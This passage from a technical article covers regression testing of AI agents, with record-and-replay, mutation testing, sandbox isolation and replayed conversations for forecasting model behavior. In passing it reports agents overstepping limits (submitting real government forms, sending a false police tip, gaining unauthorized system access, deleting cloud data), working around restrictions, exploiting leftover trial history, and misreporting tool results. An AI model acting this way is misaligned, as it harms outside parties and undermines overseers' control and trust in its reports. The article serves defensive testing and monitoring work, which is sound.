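# Continuous regression testing for AI agents: replayed scenarios, layer ablations and judge drift

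## Regression testing when the software is an AI agent

Regression testing means rerunning a program's existing tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. A regression is a feature that used to work and no longer does. Developers often cause regressions while fixing something else. A change in the program's environment, such as an operating system update, can also cause one even if the code stays the same.

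Most software teams run these tests as part of continuous integration (CI), in which every developer merges work into a shared codebase at least once a day and an automated build tests each merge. Martin Fowler's *Continuous Integration* (2024), a widely read description of the practice, holds that one failing test fails the whole build ("99.9% green is still red"). Because every merge triggers its own build, developers can trace a failure to the latest merge. Some teams hold each change on a separate branch until its build passes. To keep developers from waiting, Fowler recommends splitting the build into two stages. The first takes about ten minutes and replaces slow services with simple stand-ins. The second uses the real database and may take a couple of hours.

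The strict standard and the easy diagnosis both assume that unchanged code gives an unchanged result. Programmers call a test that breaks this assumption flaky and treat the flakiness as a defect to repair, but an AI agent's results vary in normal operation even when its code stays the same.

### The parts of an agent and of its tests

An agent is a language model and the software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. That software, called the harness, contains the prompts, tool connections, memory and control flow. Most agents in commercial use also have control layers, which filter, check or block the agent's inputs, outputs or actions.

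A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a $38 kettle arrived cracked. An input filter first scans the message for attempts to manipulate the agent, such as a hidden instruction to refund every order on the account. If the message passes, a language model reads it, looks up the order and the refund policy, and calls a refund tool with an order number and an amount. Before any money moves, ordinary code checks that the amount doesn't exceed what the customer paid and sends any refund above $100 to a member of staff. Finally, a judge, which is a second language model with a written rubric, reads the drafted reply and either approves it or holds it back.

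The check on the refund tool is useful even for an agent that can read an order. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) builds one of its six test incidents around this kind of error, with an agent that took the refund amount from the order number. An agent making that mistake on order 4417 would refund $4,417 for a kettle.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide from January 2026, describes the parts of an agent test. A fixed test case, which Anthropic calls a task and other teams call a scenario, has a starting state, inputs and criteria for success. A trial is one run of the agent on a scenario, and the transcript is the full record of that run, including every model output, tool call and tool result. Graders score the transcript, the final state of the environment, or both. The final state needs its own check because an agent can report success without achieving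 it. In Anthropic's example, the agent says at the end of the transcript that a flight is booked, but the test should pass only if the reservation exists in the database.

The cracked-kettle scenario starts with a delivered $38 order and no refunds on record. The trial succeeds if the database afterwards holds exactly one refund of $38 for that order and the reply tells the customer when to expect the money. Every trial needs a fresh copy of the starting state, because a refund left over from the first trial would make the second look like a duplicate claim, which the agent would be right to refuse. Leftover data can also help an agent. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

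Graders come in three kinds:

- **Code** can compare the refund table with the expected row. It gives the same verdict every time at almost no cost, but it rejects valid answers that its programmer did not foresee.
- **A model**, that is, a judge, can assess whether a reply explains the refund clearly. Its verdict on the same reply can vary, however, and it needs calibration against people's verdicts.
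- **People** provide the standard against which a team calibrates its judge, but they are too slow and expensive to grade every change.

Anthropic advises teams to grade with code where possible, use models where necessary, and have people validate the rest. It also recommends grading what the agent produced instead of the path it took, since agents often find valid routes that the test's designer missed. Its own sample refund test departs from this slightly by requiring the agent to call an identity check. That seems right, because an agent that issues a refund without checking who is asking has made a mistake even if the money reaches the right person.

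In the shop's tests, code grades the refund table and the judge grades the reply, using the same model and rubric as for live replies. A trial passes only if both graders pass it.

### Capability suites and regression suites

A team can collect scenarios into two kinds of suite, which should have different pass rates. A capability suite measures what the agent can do at all. Anthropic argues that it should start with a low pass rate, to give the team something to improve. A regression suite checks that the agent still handles everything it used to handle. Its pass rate should stay near 100%, so that any drop is a sign that something has broken.

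Scenarios move from the first suite to the second, a step that Anthropic calls graduating. Suppose the shop wants its agent to refund an order that the customer paid for partly with a gift card, so the refund has to be split between the gift card and the other payment method. At first the agent succeeds in 6 trials out of 20. The team rewrites the tool's description and adds an example to the prompt, and the agent then succeeds in 20 out of 20. The team can learn little more about the agent's capability from this scenario, but can now use it to check whether a later prompt edit breaks split refunds. So the team moves it to the regression suite and runs it after every change.

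Regression scenarios also come from failures. MLflow's *Regression Testing and CI/CD*, the documentation of an open-source toolkit for testing AI applications, tells teams to turn each production failure into a test that uses the same input and checks for the behavior they wanted. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 such cases a good start. Some cases should require the agent to refuse, because an agent that refunds everyone would get a perfect score on a suite in which every customer is owed a refund.

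MLflow keeps Fowler's standard, under which one failed assertion fails the check and blocks the change, as in a unit test. This is too strict for an agent. Suppose the shop has 50 regression scenarios, each of which passes 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that every scenario passes in a single run is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. A gate (the automatic rule that lets a change through or blocks it) built on that standard would block nearly two in three harmless changes. Teams would soon learn to rerun the suite until it passed, which defeats the purpose of the gate.

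One response is to compare groups of related cases, such as all late refund claims, instead of single cases. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing which tests to run, takes this idea from earlier work by Ma and colleagues. Another response is to run several trials per scenario and use a statistical rule to decide whether the agent got worse.

Both cost more than an ordinary test run, and the usual way to save money, running only the tests a change affects, is hard to apply to agents. In conventional software, a tool can trace which tests exercise an edited line. But *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that a change to an agent does not directly identify the test cases it affects. One new sentence in the refund agent's prompt might alter its behavior in any of the 50 scenarios.

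### Why the same input gives different results

The most familiar cause is sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token it could write next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the probabilities favor the highest-scoring token. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities.

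*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a support agent, much like the refund agent, that has four possible next moves, each treated as a single token for simplicity. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating to a human 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, in that order. About one run in five therefore escalates a case where most runs would look up the order, and its later steps differ too, because each builds on the earlier ones. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of a lookup rises to 87%. At zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

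Setting the temperature to zero does not make hosted models repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the reason to the way servers group requests. Computers round when they add numbers, so the order of additions can slightly change a sum. A server processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. One customer's result therefore depends on how busy the server is. Usually the difference is too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model chooses.

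The lab sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of the new routines took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a popular open-source model server. This option helps teams that host their own model, but teams that rent one from a provider cannot control the batches.

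Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times per configuration on 500 software tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reliably reduce the spread, and in one case the standard deviation grew from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Total scores also hide many of the changes in individual results, since a task that newly fails can cancel out one that newly passes. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of the same coding model at temperature zero and found that 113 of 980 web-development tasks, or 11.5%, flipped between pass and fail.

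These figures probably overstate the noise in a healthy regression suite. The agents in both studies failed many of their tasks, and random variation is largest for scenarios that the agent passes about half the time. For a scenario with success rate p, the variance of a single trial is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% but only about 0.02 at 98%. This is a reason to let scenarios graduate late.

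A stronger objection to testing at temperature zero is that it can amount to testing a different agent. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one model solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and only 20.4% at zero. A team that ships its agent at a temperature of 1 learns little from tests run at zero. With some models, teams can no longer choose the temperature at all. OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, notes in its documentation that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, and users in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, report that GPT-5 models reject it with an error.

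Even a perfectly repeatable model would not make the agent repeatable, because its tools read data that changes. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days and the kettle arrived 29 days before the team recorded the scenario. If the test runs two days later with a live clock, the agent should refuse the refund, and a test that still expects $38 will fail an agent that correctly refuses. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing such inputs by using a copy of the database or recorded tool results. Chawla and Koul propose cut-point replay, which serves chosen steps of a past run from a recording and runs the others live.

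Finally, the provider may replace the model without notice. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes a testing framework for agents, opens with a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after a silent model update. It calls such cases a daily reality but names no company or date, so the numbers are best read as an illustration. Silent updates do happen, though. Sampling and batch effects scatter results around a stable success rate, so more trials average them out, but a new model shifts the rate itself. It also breaks the CI rule that a failure points to the latest merge, because the model can change when nothing has been merged. A team that tests only when it changes something will miss the update until customers report problems, so the suite should also run on a schedule.

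### Three explanations for one falling score

Suppose the shop runs its 50 scenarios four times each, for 200 trials. Last week 196 trials passed (98%), but today only 176 did (88%). A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the test environment is sound, the fault could lie in the agent, a control layer or the judge.

| Source of the fall | What changed | Refunds in the database | Replies |
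|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | A shorter prompt no longer mentions the 30-day limit | Wrong: late claims get paid | Clear and polite, but they promise money the shop does not owe |
| Control layer | A new filter rule blocks every message containing "ignore", including "please ignore my last email" | Missing: the model never received the message | A stock refusal |
| Judge | An update to the judge's model makes it fail any reply without an apology | Correct | As good as last week's |

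The score is 88% in each case, but each needs a different repair. If the judge changed, rewriting the agent's prompt could do harm, because the team would be making a sound agent apologize just to bring the score back up.

In simple cases like these, the final state and a few transcripts are enough to find the cause, but real cases can be harder. If a filter deletes one suspicious sentence instead of blocking the whole message, the agent may refund the wrong item, and the transcript will make the model look careless. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and concluded that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce scientific results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected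 "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell how much of the 53-point gain came from each.

A steady score can also mislead. If a prompt edit makes the refund agent's replies worse in the same week that an update makes the judge more lenient, the suite may still report 98%. To catch this, the team needs a separate check for judge drift, such as having the judge re-score old replies that people have already graded.

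## Turning a recorded failure into a repeatable test

Suppose the shop's refund tool originally had no checks, and the model once used the order number as the amount, so the shop refunded $4,417 for the kettle. The team adds the check against the price paid, and now wants evidence that it would have stopped this refund and a test that will fail if someone later removes it.

Running the agent again on the same message is an unreliable way to reproduce the failure. If the model requests the wrong amount in 1 run out of 50, the chance that 20 new runs all request the right amount is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%, so the team would probably never see its new check catch the error. Record and replay, which programmers have long used to debug ordinary software, avoids this problem. The team stores the original run, including the wrong amount, and feeds it to the new code.

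### Recording the run

Chronicle, the tool that Chawla and Koul built, records an agent only where a second run could turn out differently. These are the points where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses a route, such as passing a complaint to a billing agent instead of a delivery agent. The developer marks each point with a one-line annotation in the code. Whenever a run passes a marked point, Chronicle stores the input, the output and details such as the model version and sampling settings. It files the record under the point's name and a running count. Leaving out the input filter and the judge, the kettle run produces five records:

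| Record | Input | Stored output |
|---|---|---|
| agent[1] | The customer's message | Look up order 4417 |
| lookup_order[1] | Order 4417 | Kettle, $38, delivered |
| agent[2] | The order details | Refund $4,417 on order 4417 |
| issue_refund[1] | Order 4417, $4,417 | Paid |
| agent[3] | The payment confirmation | A reply telling the customer to expect $4,417 |

A record holds a step's input and output, but not the work in between. That is enough as long as the output depends only on the input. A step that reads a clock or a database breaks this condition, so the shop should pass the current date to its 30-day rule as an explicit input, which the recording then captures. Chronicle also can't detect a call that the developer forgot to mark, so that call runs live in every replay.

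The recording contains whatever the customer wrote, along with tool arguments and possibly passwords. Since the team will keep it in the shared codebase, Chronicle removes sensitive values before saving anything but preserves the structure that the tests rely on. In the kettle run, the order number and both amounts have to stay, but the customer's name and address can be removed. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a similar recorder in cagent, the company's software for running agents. Docker considers its recordings safe to share with the code because cagent strips the request headers that carry login keys. That seems too optimistic for a customer service agent, since the request body would contain the customer's name and address.

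### Full replay and cut-point replay

In a full replay, every marked point returns its stored output, so the agent makes no model calls and pays no refunds. Only the code between the marked points runs. It reads the model's output, picks out the tool and its arguments, and passes the result back. If the team rewrites that code, a full replay checks it against a real run within milliseconds. But it can't test the new refund check, because the stored output of issue_refund[1] is "Paid" and the replay returns that whatever the tool's code now contains.

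A cut-point replay runs chosen steps live and serves the others from the recording. The team can test the refund check in three steps:

1. Serve agent[1], lookup_order[1] and agent[2] from the recording. The agent reaches the refund step with a request for $4,417, exactly as it did on the day of the incident.
2. Run issue_refund[1] live with the new code, using a test payment account.
3. Assert that no money left the account.

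The old tool pays $4,417 and fails the test, while the new tool rejects the payment and passes. These results are the same on every run because the model's choice of amount, the unpredictable part, comes from the recording.

The team still has to decide whether to replay agent[3], which writes the reply, from the recording or run it live. The recorded reply will promise the customer a $4,417 payment that the tool has just rejected. This doesn't matter if the test checks only the payment. To test how the agent explains a refusal, the team has to run agent[3] live, and the result will vary from trial to trial.

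This test also can't show whether the model still confuses order numbers with amounts. If the team adds a sentence to the prompt explaining that the amount should be the price paid, they can test it only by running agent[2] live, because the stored output came from the old prompt. The mistake happens in 1 of 50 runs, so they will need many trials.

### Chronicle's results

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six incidents. Five were the oversized refund, a payment in the wrong currency, an email to too wide an audience, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. In the sixth, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 of stock sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. For each incident, they wrote a tool without a guard, a tool with a guard, and a harmless rewording.

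The cut-point tests failed the unguarded tool and passed the guarded and reworded versions in all six cases. They also passed 30 other rewordings that did not affect safety. A test that took every step from the recording failed all three versions in every case, because it kept returning the original unsafe result. Full replays of the six runs, repeated 20 times, showed no differences.

Replaying all six incidents once took about 3.5 milliseconds and made no calls to a model provider. Recording added a median of 23 microseconds per step. To compare that with a real model's response time, Chawla and Koul timed 50 calls to a small open model with recording on and 50 with it off. Calls averaged 3,136 milliseconds with recording and 3,045 without, a difference well within the normal variation between calls.

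These results show that the mechanism works, but they provide little evidence of how many faults it would catch in practice. The models in the six agents were simple functions with fixed answers, so 20 identical replays were almost guaranteed. Each agent had only three steps (model, tool, model), with no loops or retries. Chawla and Koul also wrote the incidents, guards and assertions together, and they acknowledge all these limits.

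The fully recorded test is also a weak baseline. An ordinary unit test that calls the new refund tool with order 4417 and an amount of $4,417 would catch the same fault without a recording. Replay should be more useful in long runs where a bad tool call depends on a dozen earlier steps that a developer would struggle to rebuild by hand, but Chronicle's benchmark contains no such runs.

### Mutation testing

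A test that catches one missing guard might still miss a faulty one. To check, Chawla and Koul used mutation testing, in which a program makes many small changes to working code, such as turning "greater than" into "less than". Each altered copy is called a mutant. A test kills a mutant if it gives the mutant a different verdict from the original code.

The shop's new refund tool might look like this:

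```python
def issue_refund(order, amount):
    if amount > order.paid:
        return "refused"
    pay(order, amount)
    if amount == order.paid:
        close(order)
    return "refunded"
```

The cut-point test asserts that the recorded request for $4,417 moves no money. Four possible mutants fare as follows:

| Mutation | Effect on the recorded request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `<` | The tool pays $4,417 | Killed |
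| `>` becomes `>=` | None: the tool still refuses | Survives |
| `==` becomes `!=` | None: the tool refuses before it reaches this line | Survives |
| `"refused"` becomes `""` | The tool refuses but returns an empty label | Survives, because the test checks only the money |

Chawla and Koul generated 192 mutants of their six guarded tools. The cut-point tests killed 51. The test that served every step from the recording killed none because it never ran the tools. Of the 141 survivors, 31 changed only details that the assertions deliberately ignored, such as a status label. No test built on these recordings could have killed the other 110. Some of these changed code that the recorded request never reached, and others altered the guard without changing its decision on that request.

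Of the 82 mutants that changed the tools' behavior on the recorded request, the tests killed 62%. These included every mutant that let the recorded unsafe action through, which is the failure the tests were written to catch.

The 110 are the greater concern. In the shop's tool, the mutant with `>=` would refuse every customer who asked for a full refund, because a full refund equals the price paid. The recording of the incident can't expose this fault because it contains only one amount. A recording of an ordinary $38 refund would expose it, and would catch the mutant that fails to close the order. A team that records an incident should also record a similar run that went well, and test every new guard against both.

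### Writing the model's answers by hand

A team can also keep the model's answers constant without a recording, by writing them in advance. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers at BMW and Amazon Web Services do this. Their structural tests examine the steps inside an agent rather than only its final answer. In each test, a trace records every model call and tool call, while a mock, a stand-in with the same interface as the model, returns the prewritten answers. Assertions then compare the trace with the expected behavior.

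One of their tests covers an agent that helps drivers with their cars. As in a cut-point replay, the beginning is fixed. The developer scripts the greeting and the vehicle check, then switches to the real model when the driver asks for winter tires. The assertions check that the agent looked up the available appointments and booked the right one. Because they check tool calls instead of wording, developers can translate the customer's message into German or Chinese and keep the rest of the test. However, the booking includes a free-text reason, which the test expects to be "install winter tires", so an exact comparison would fail an agent that wrote "fit winter tires" and booked the right slot.

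Kohl and colleagues warn that a test that mocks every component reveals little about how the components work together, which is consistent with the score of zero in Chronicle's mutation study. Their evidence is weaker than Chronicle's because they did not measure how many faults the tests caught. They report that their developers found faults faster and that the driver agent's tests executed 96% of its code, and they call for a larger quantitative study.

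Scripts can cover situations that have never occurred, such as a customer who claims the same refund in two languages. Recordings preserve odd details that a developer would not invent, such as an order number in the amount field. The two methods also work well together when an agent has changed so much that an old recording no longer fits. Chawla and Koul recommend recording again in that case, as does Docker, but a new recording would usually miss a rare failure. In the kettle run, 49 out of 50 new recordings would contain the correct amount. The team should therefore record the new run and then write the old mistake into it by hand.

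### Calls with no recorded answer

Replay is hardest when a change makes the agent take steps that the original run didn't. Suppose the team adds an instruction to check for earlier refunds before paying, and the live model in the kettle scenario now calls `list_refunds`. The original run never called this tool, so the recording has no response to return.

Some replay tools may not detect a changed call. Chronicle finds stored answers by name and count, and stops if the agent makes more or fewer calls of a given name than the recording contains. It would stop at list_refunds if the team had set that tool to answer from the recording. But if the agent looked up order 4471 instead of 4417, the count would still match, and Chronicle would return the recorded details for the kettle. The count check also misses changes in the sequence of calls, so an agent that paid before checking the customer's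 identity could pass. Chawla and Koul note this second gap and suggest a way to close it. Until it is closed, a team needs an explicit assertion wherever the sequence matters.

Docker's cagent compares the contents of each model request with the recording, which makes it more sensitive to change. This is a problem for one use Docker proposes, recording one session with an expensive model and then trying 100 versions of the agent's configuration against it for free. If a new version changes the prompt, either the request no longer matches or the recording returns an answer to the old prompt, so the developer doesn't learn how the model would respond to the new one.

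Kitaru, a replay tool from the software company ZenML, is designed for changes of this kind. It reruns the whole agent with a live model and can return recorded results for the tool calls. ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it* recommends replaying the original run unchanged before testing a change. If the unchanged replay differs from the original, something outside the recording affects the result, and no comparison based on it is reliable. This is good advice for frequent failures, but it doesn't help much with the kettle, because a live model would request the correct amount in 49 out of 50 unchanged replays. To reproduce a rare model mistake, developers need a tool like Chronicle, which can return the mistake itself.

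When a tool call has no stored answer, a team can stop the test, simulate the tool or run it in a sandbox.

**Stopping the test** is the safest default because it never gives the agent false information. Kitaru offers this as a setting, and ZenML points out that a missing answer shows that the change sent the agent down a new path. It doesn't show whether the new path is worse. For example, checking for earlier refunds is an improvement, but a gate that counted it as a failure would block it.

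Leaving stopped replays out of the score is no better, because it omits the cases that the change affected most. If 20 of 50 replays stop and 29 of the other 30 pass, the pass rate is 97%, but it covers only the cases in which the agent kept to its old path. The team should report the stopped replays separately and find another way to test those cases.

**Simulating the tool** keeps the test running. The simplest version is a fixed answer, such as "no earlier refunds". This is correct for the kettle, but if the team uses the same answer in a scenario about a customer who claims twice, the agent will pay twice and fail the test, even though the simulated answer caused the mistake. Kitaru can also search a wider set of recordings for an answer. The example in ZenML's *Build a regression suite from production* searches a fixed, numbered set of 50 recorded sessions. But the answer may come from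 a different moment. If the same customer wrote again a week later, the later recording would show that the shop had already refunded the kettle. OpenAI also simulated tool answers in its study of replayed conversations, which the next section covers.

Kitaru can instead return an error and let the agent respond to it. This is a useful test of how the agent handles a broken tool, but it no longer tests whether the agent refunds the kettle correctly.

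**A resettable sandbox** is a working copy of the shop's systems that returns to a known state before each trial. It can handle calls that nobody foresaw, and its responses stay consistent. For example, after the agent refunds $38, list_refunds shows that refund. However, a sandbox takes work to build and to keep in step with the real systems. Kohl and colleagues chose simulation to avoid this work in one of their projects, an agent that diagnoses cloud failures. They scripted the tools' responses instead of setting up test accounts with particular faults.

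For the refund agent, it makes sense to run the order database and the payment service in a sandbox, because the agent changes them and later steps depend on those changes. A fixed answer is enough for a tool that only reads the returns policy. Any other unrecorded call should stop the test until someone decides how to answer it.

### Isolating the live steps

A live step in a test can do real damage. By default, Kitaru sends tool calls to the real tools, and ZenML warns that replaying a refund this way refunds the card again. It also warns that the command to start a replay may succeed on the server even if the developer sees a network error, so a developer who tries again could cause two more refunds. With the OpenAI Agents SDK, a popular agent framework, developers can't make recorded answers the default and have to name each tool they want to replay. A tool added later will therefore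 run for real unless someone also updates the test.

Agents can cause harm in tests even when nobody intends them to touch a real system. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, and reached data behind a fee or access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic rates the real-world impact as minimal.

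Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two failures that matter to anyone who builds a sandbox. In one, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission, but it expected one more confirmation page and submitted the form several times.

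The best-known case, which involved no faulty sandbox, occurred on July 18, 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. According to Search Engine Journal, Claude's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic found the tip on September 28.

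These were open-ended evaluations, not replays, and a refund agent has far fewer ways to reach the outside world. But replay can create the same conditions. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task, and many of the tasks were unclear or impossible. A replay that returns an error for an unrecorded call can also make a task impossible. If the real payment service is reachable, the agent may work around the error by using it.

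Instructions are not enough to keep a test isolated. The test environment should contain no keys to the real payment service, and its network should block every address outside the sandbox. If the sandbox fails to start, the test should stop instead of running against the real systems.

The team also has to check that the isolation works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test connected to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. As a simple precaution, each test run can start by trying to reach a public website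 and stop if it connects.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitoring classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, Anthropic tested its newer safeguards against the reported incidents, and they blocked every one. Like Chronicle's six out of six, that result covers only known incidents. Anthropic has also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards catch such behavior reliably.

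## Replaying past conversations with a new model

The cut-point test of the refund tool uses a recorded model answer to test new code. To test a replacement model instead, the team can take last month's conversations, delete the old model's reply at some point in each, let the new model answer from there, and count the bad replies.

People call both methods replay, but they hold different parts of the system constant. The left column below describes the method Chawla and Koul tested.

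| | Testing new code | Testing a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Comes from the recording | The model's answers | The conversation up to a chosen message |
| Runs live | The changed code | The new model |
| Recordings needed | One incident can be enough | Usually thousands |
| Result | Pass or fail, the same every time | An estimated failure rate |

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI uses this method to forecast how a new ChatGPT model will behave, and calls it Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

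1. **Sample.** Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** Let the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. **Audit.** Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
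4. **Count.** Have a judge with a fixed prompt label each known kind of misbehavior. The share of replies with that label is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, apply the same judges to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

The count can serve as a forecast only if the messages are sampled at random. A set of difficult prompts can show how a model handles hard cases, but not how often customers will present them. Suppose the shop randomly samples 5,000 messages and the new model promises a refund against policy in 15 of its replies, or 0.3%. If the shop receives 40,000 messages a month, it can expect about 120 such promises a month.

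The forecast applies only to the kinds of conversations in the sample. OpenAI used conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, after software had removed identifying details. OpenAI excluded business accounts, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. If the shop also excluded conversations with attachments, its sample would miss most reports of cracked kettles, because customers usually attach a photo.

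### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracks 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4. Its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, as in predicting 15 cases per 100,000 replies when the true rate is 10.

Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results more often than the previous model. The previous model did so 65 times per 100,000 replies, while the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 198 and the actual rate was 207. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

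A team deciding whether to release a model may care mainly about which problems will get worse. OpenAI usually tests for this with Challenging Prompts, a set of real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying past conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

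Those percentages are based on only 13 changes across three releases. Replay got 12 right and Challenging Prompts got 7. For GPT-5.4 alone, Replay got all 4 right and Challenging Prompts got 2. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where it recorded no failures for any model and so could not predict a change. When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, the gap narrowed, with Replay getting 20 of 27 right and Challenging Prompts 16.

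The assumption that every rate would stay the same was a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but not on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, but a team can't know before release which those will be. A team that assumes no change will never predict a regression, so this comparison understates replay's value to a team looking for one.

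The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also only a partial test of prediction before release. The researchers registered forecasts before the launch, then improved their method and registered new ones after the launch but before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were all retrospective.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any gap between the replayed rate and the live rate must have come mostly from the test environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

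The shop can also use this check, which applies ZenML's advice about unchanged replays to failure rates. If the current model makes bad promises in 0.3% of live replies but 0.9% of replayed ones, the team should fix the replay environment before testing a candidate model.

### How rare a failure can be

If a failure occurs in a share p of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replays is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 5,000 replays, the shop has a 99% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies, but only a 39% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 10,000. For a 95% chance, it needs about 3/p replays, which is 30,000 for the rarer failure.

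OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behavior rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

A failure can also appear without anyone noticing it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new kind of misbehavior that occurred at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 conversations, that let them rule out only new misbehavior more common than about 1 in 35,000. The evidence for the assumption is thin. The audit would have caught calculator hacking when it first appeared, in GPT-5.1, but that is a single, fairly common behavior that the researchers already knew about.

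One suggested remedy is to sample risky conversations more heavily, then weight the results by each group's share of messages. Suppose 2% of the shop's messages concern refunds above $100. The team replays 2,500 of those and 2,500 others, and finds failure rates of 1% and 0.2%. The overall estimate is 0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.2%, or about 0.22%. A plain random sample of 5,000 would have included only about 100 large-refund cases.

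### Replaying agents that use tools

A new model can reply to a past chat using only the conversation, but an agent's next step may also depend on files and services that have since changed, and an unreleased model can't safely use the live ones. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. Its main experiment drew on about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used its coding agent, Codex.

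The simulating model works better with evidence about what the real tools would have returned. OpenAI gives it four kinds:

- the original session, so that an identical call can get the identical answer, including any error
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers asked a third model, GPT-5.4, which of two sessions was real and which was simulated. Without the extra evidence, it picked the simulation as real 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of evidence, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That is encouraging, but it shows only that one model could not tell the difference, and a tool result that looks realistic can still be wrong.

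OpenAI has since used the method on a larger change of model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Because both models ran the same tasks, many faults in the simulation affect both, which makes the comparison more reliable than a forecast of either rate. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for login credentials, a regression that isn't visible in the totals.

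### Starting from public conversations

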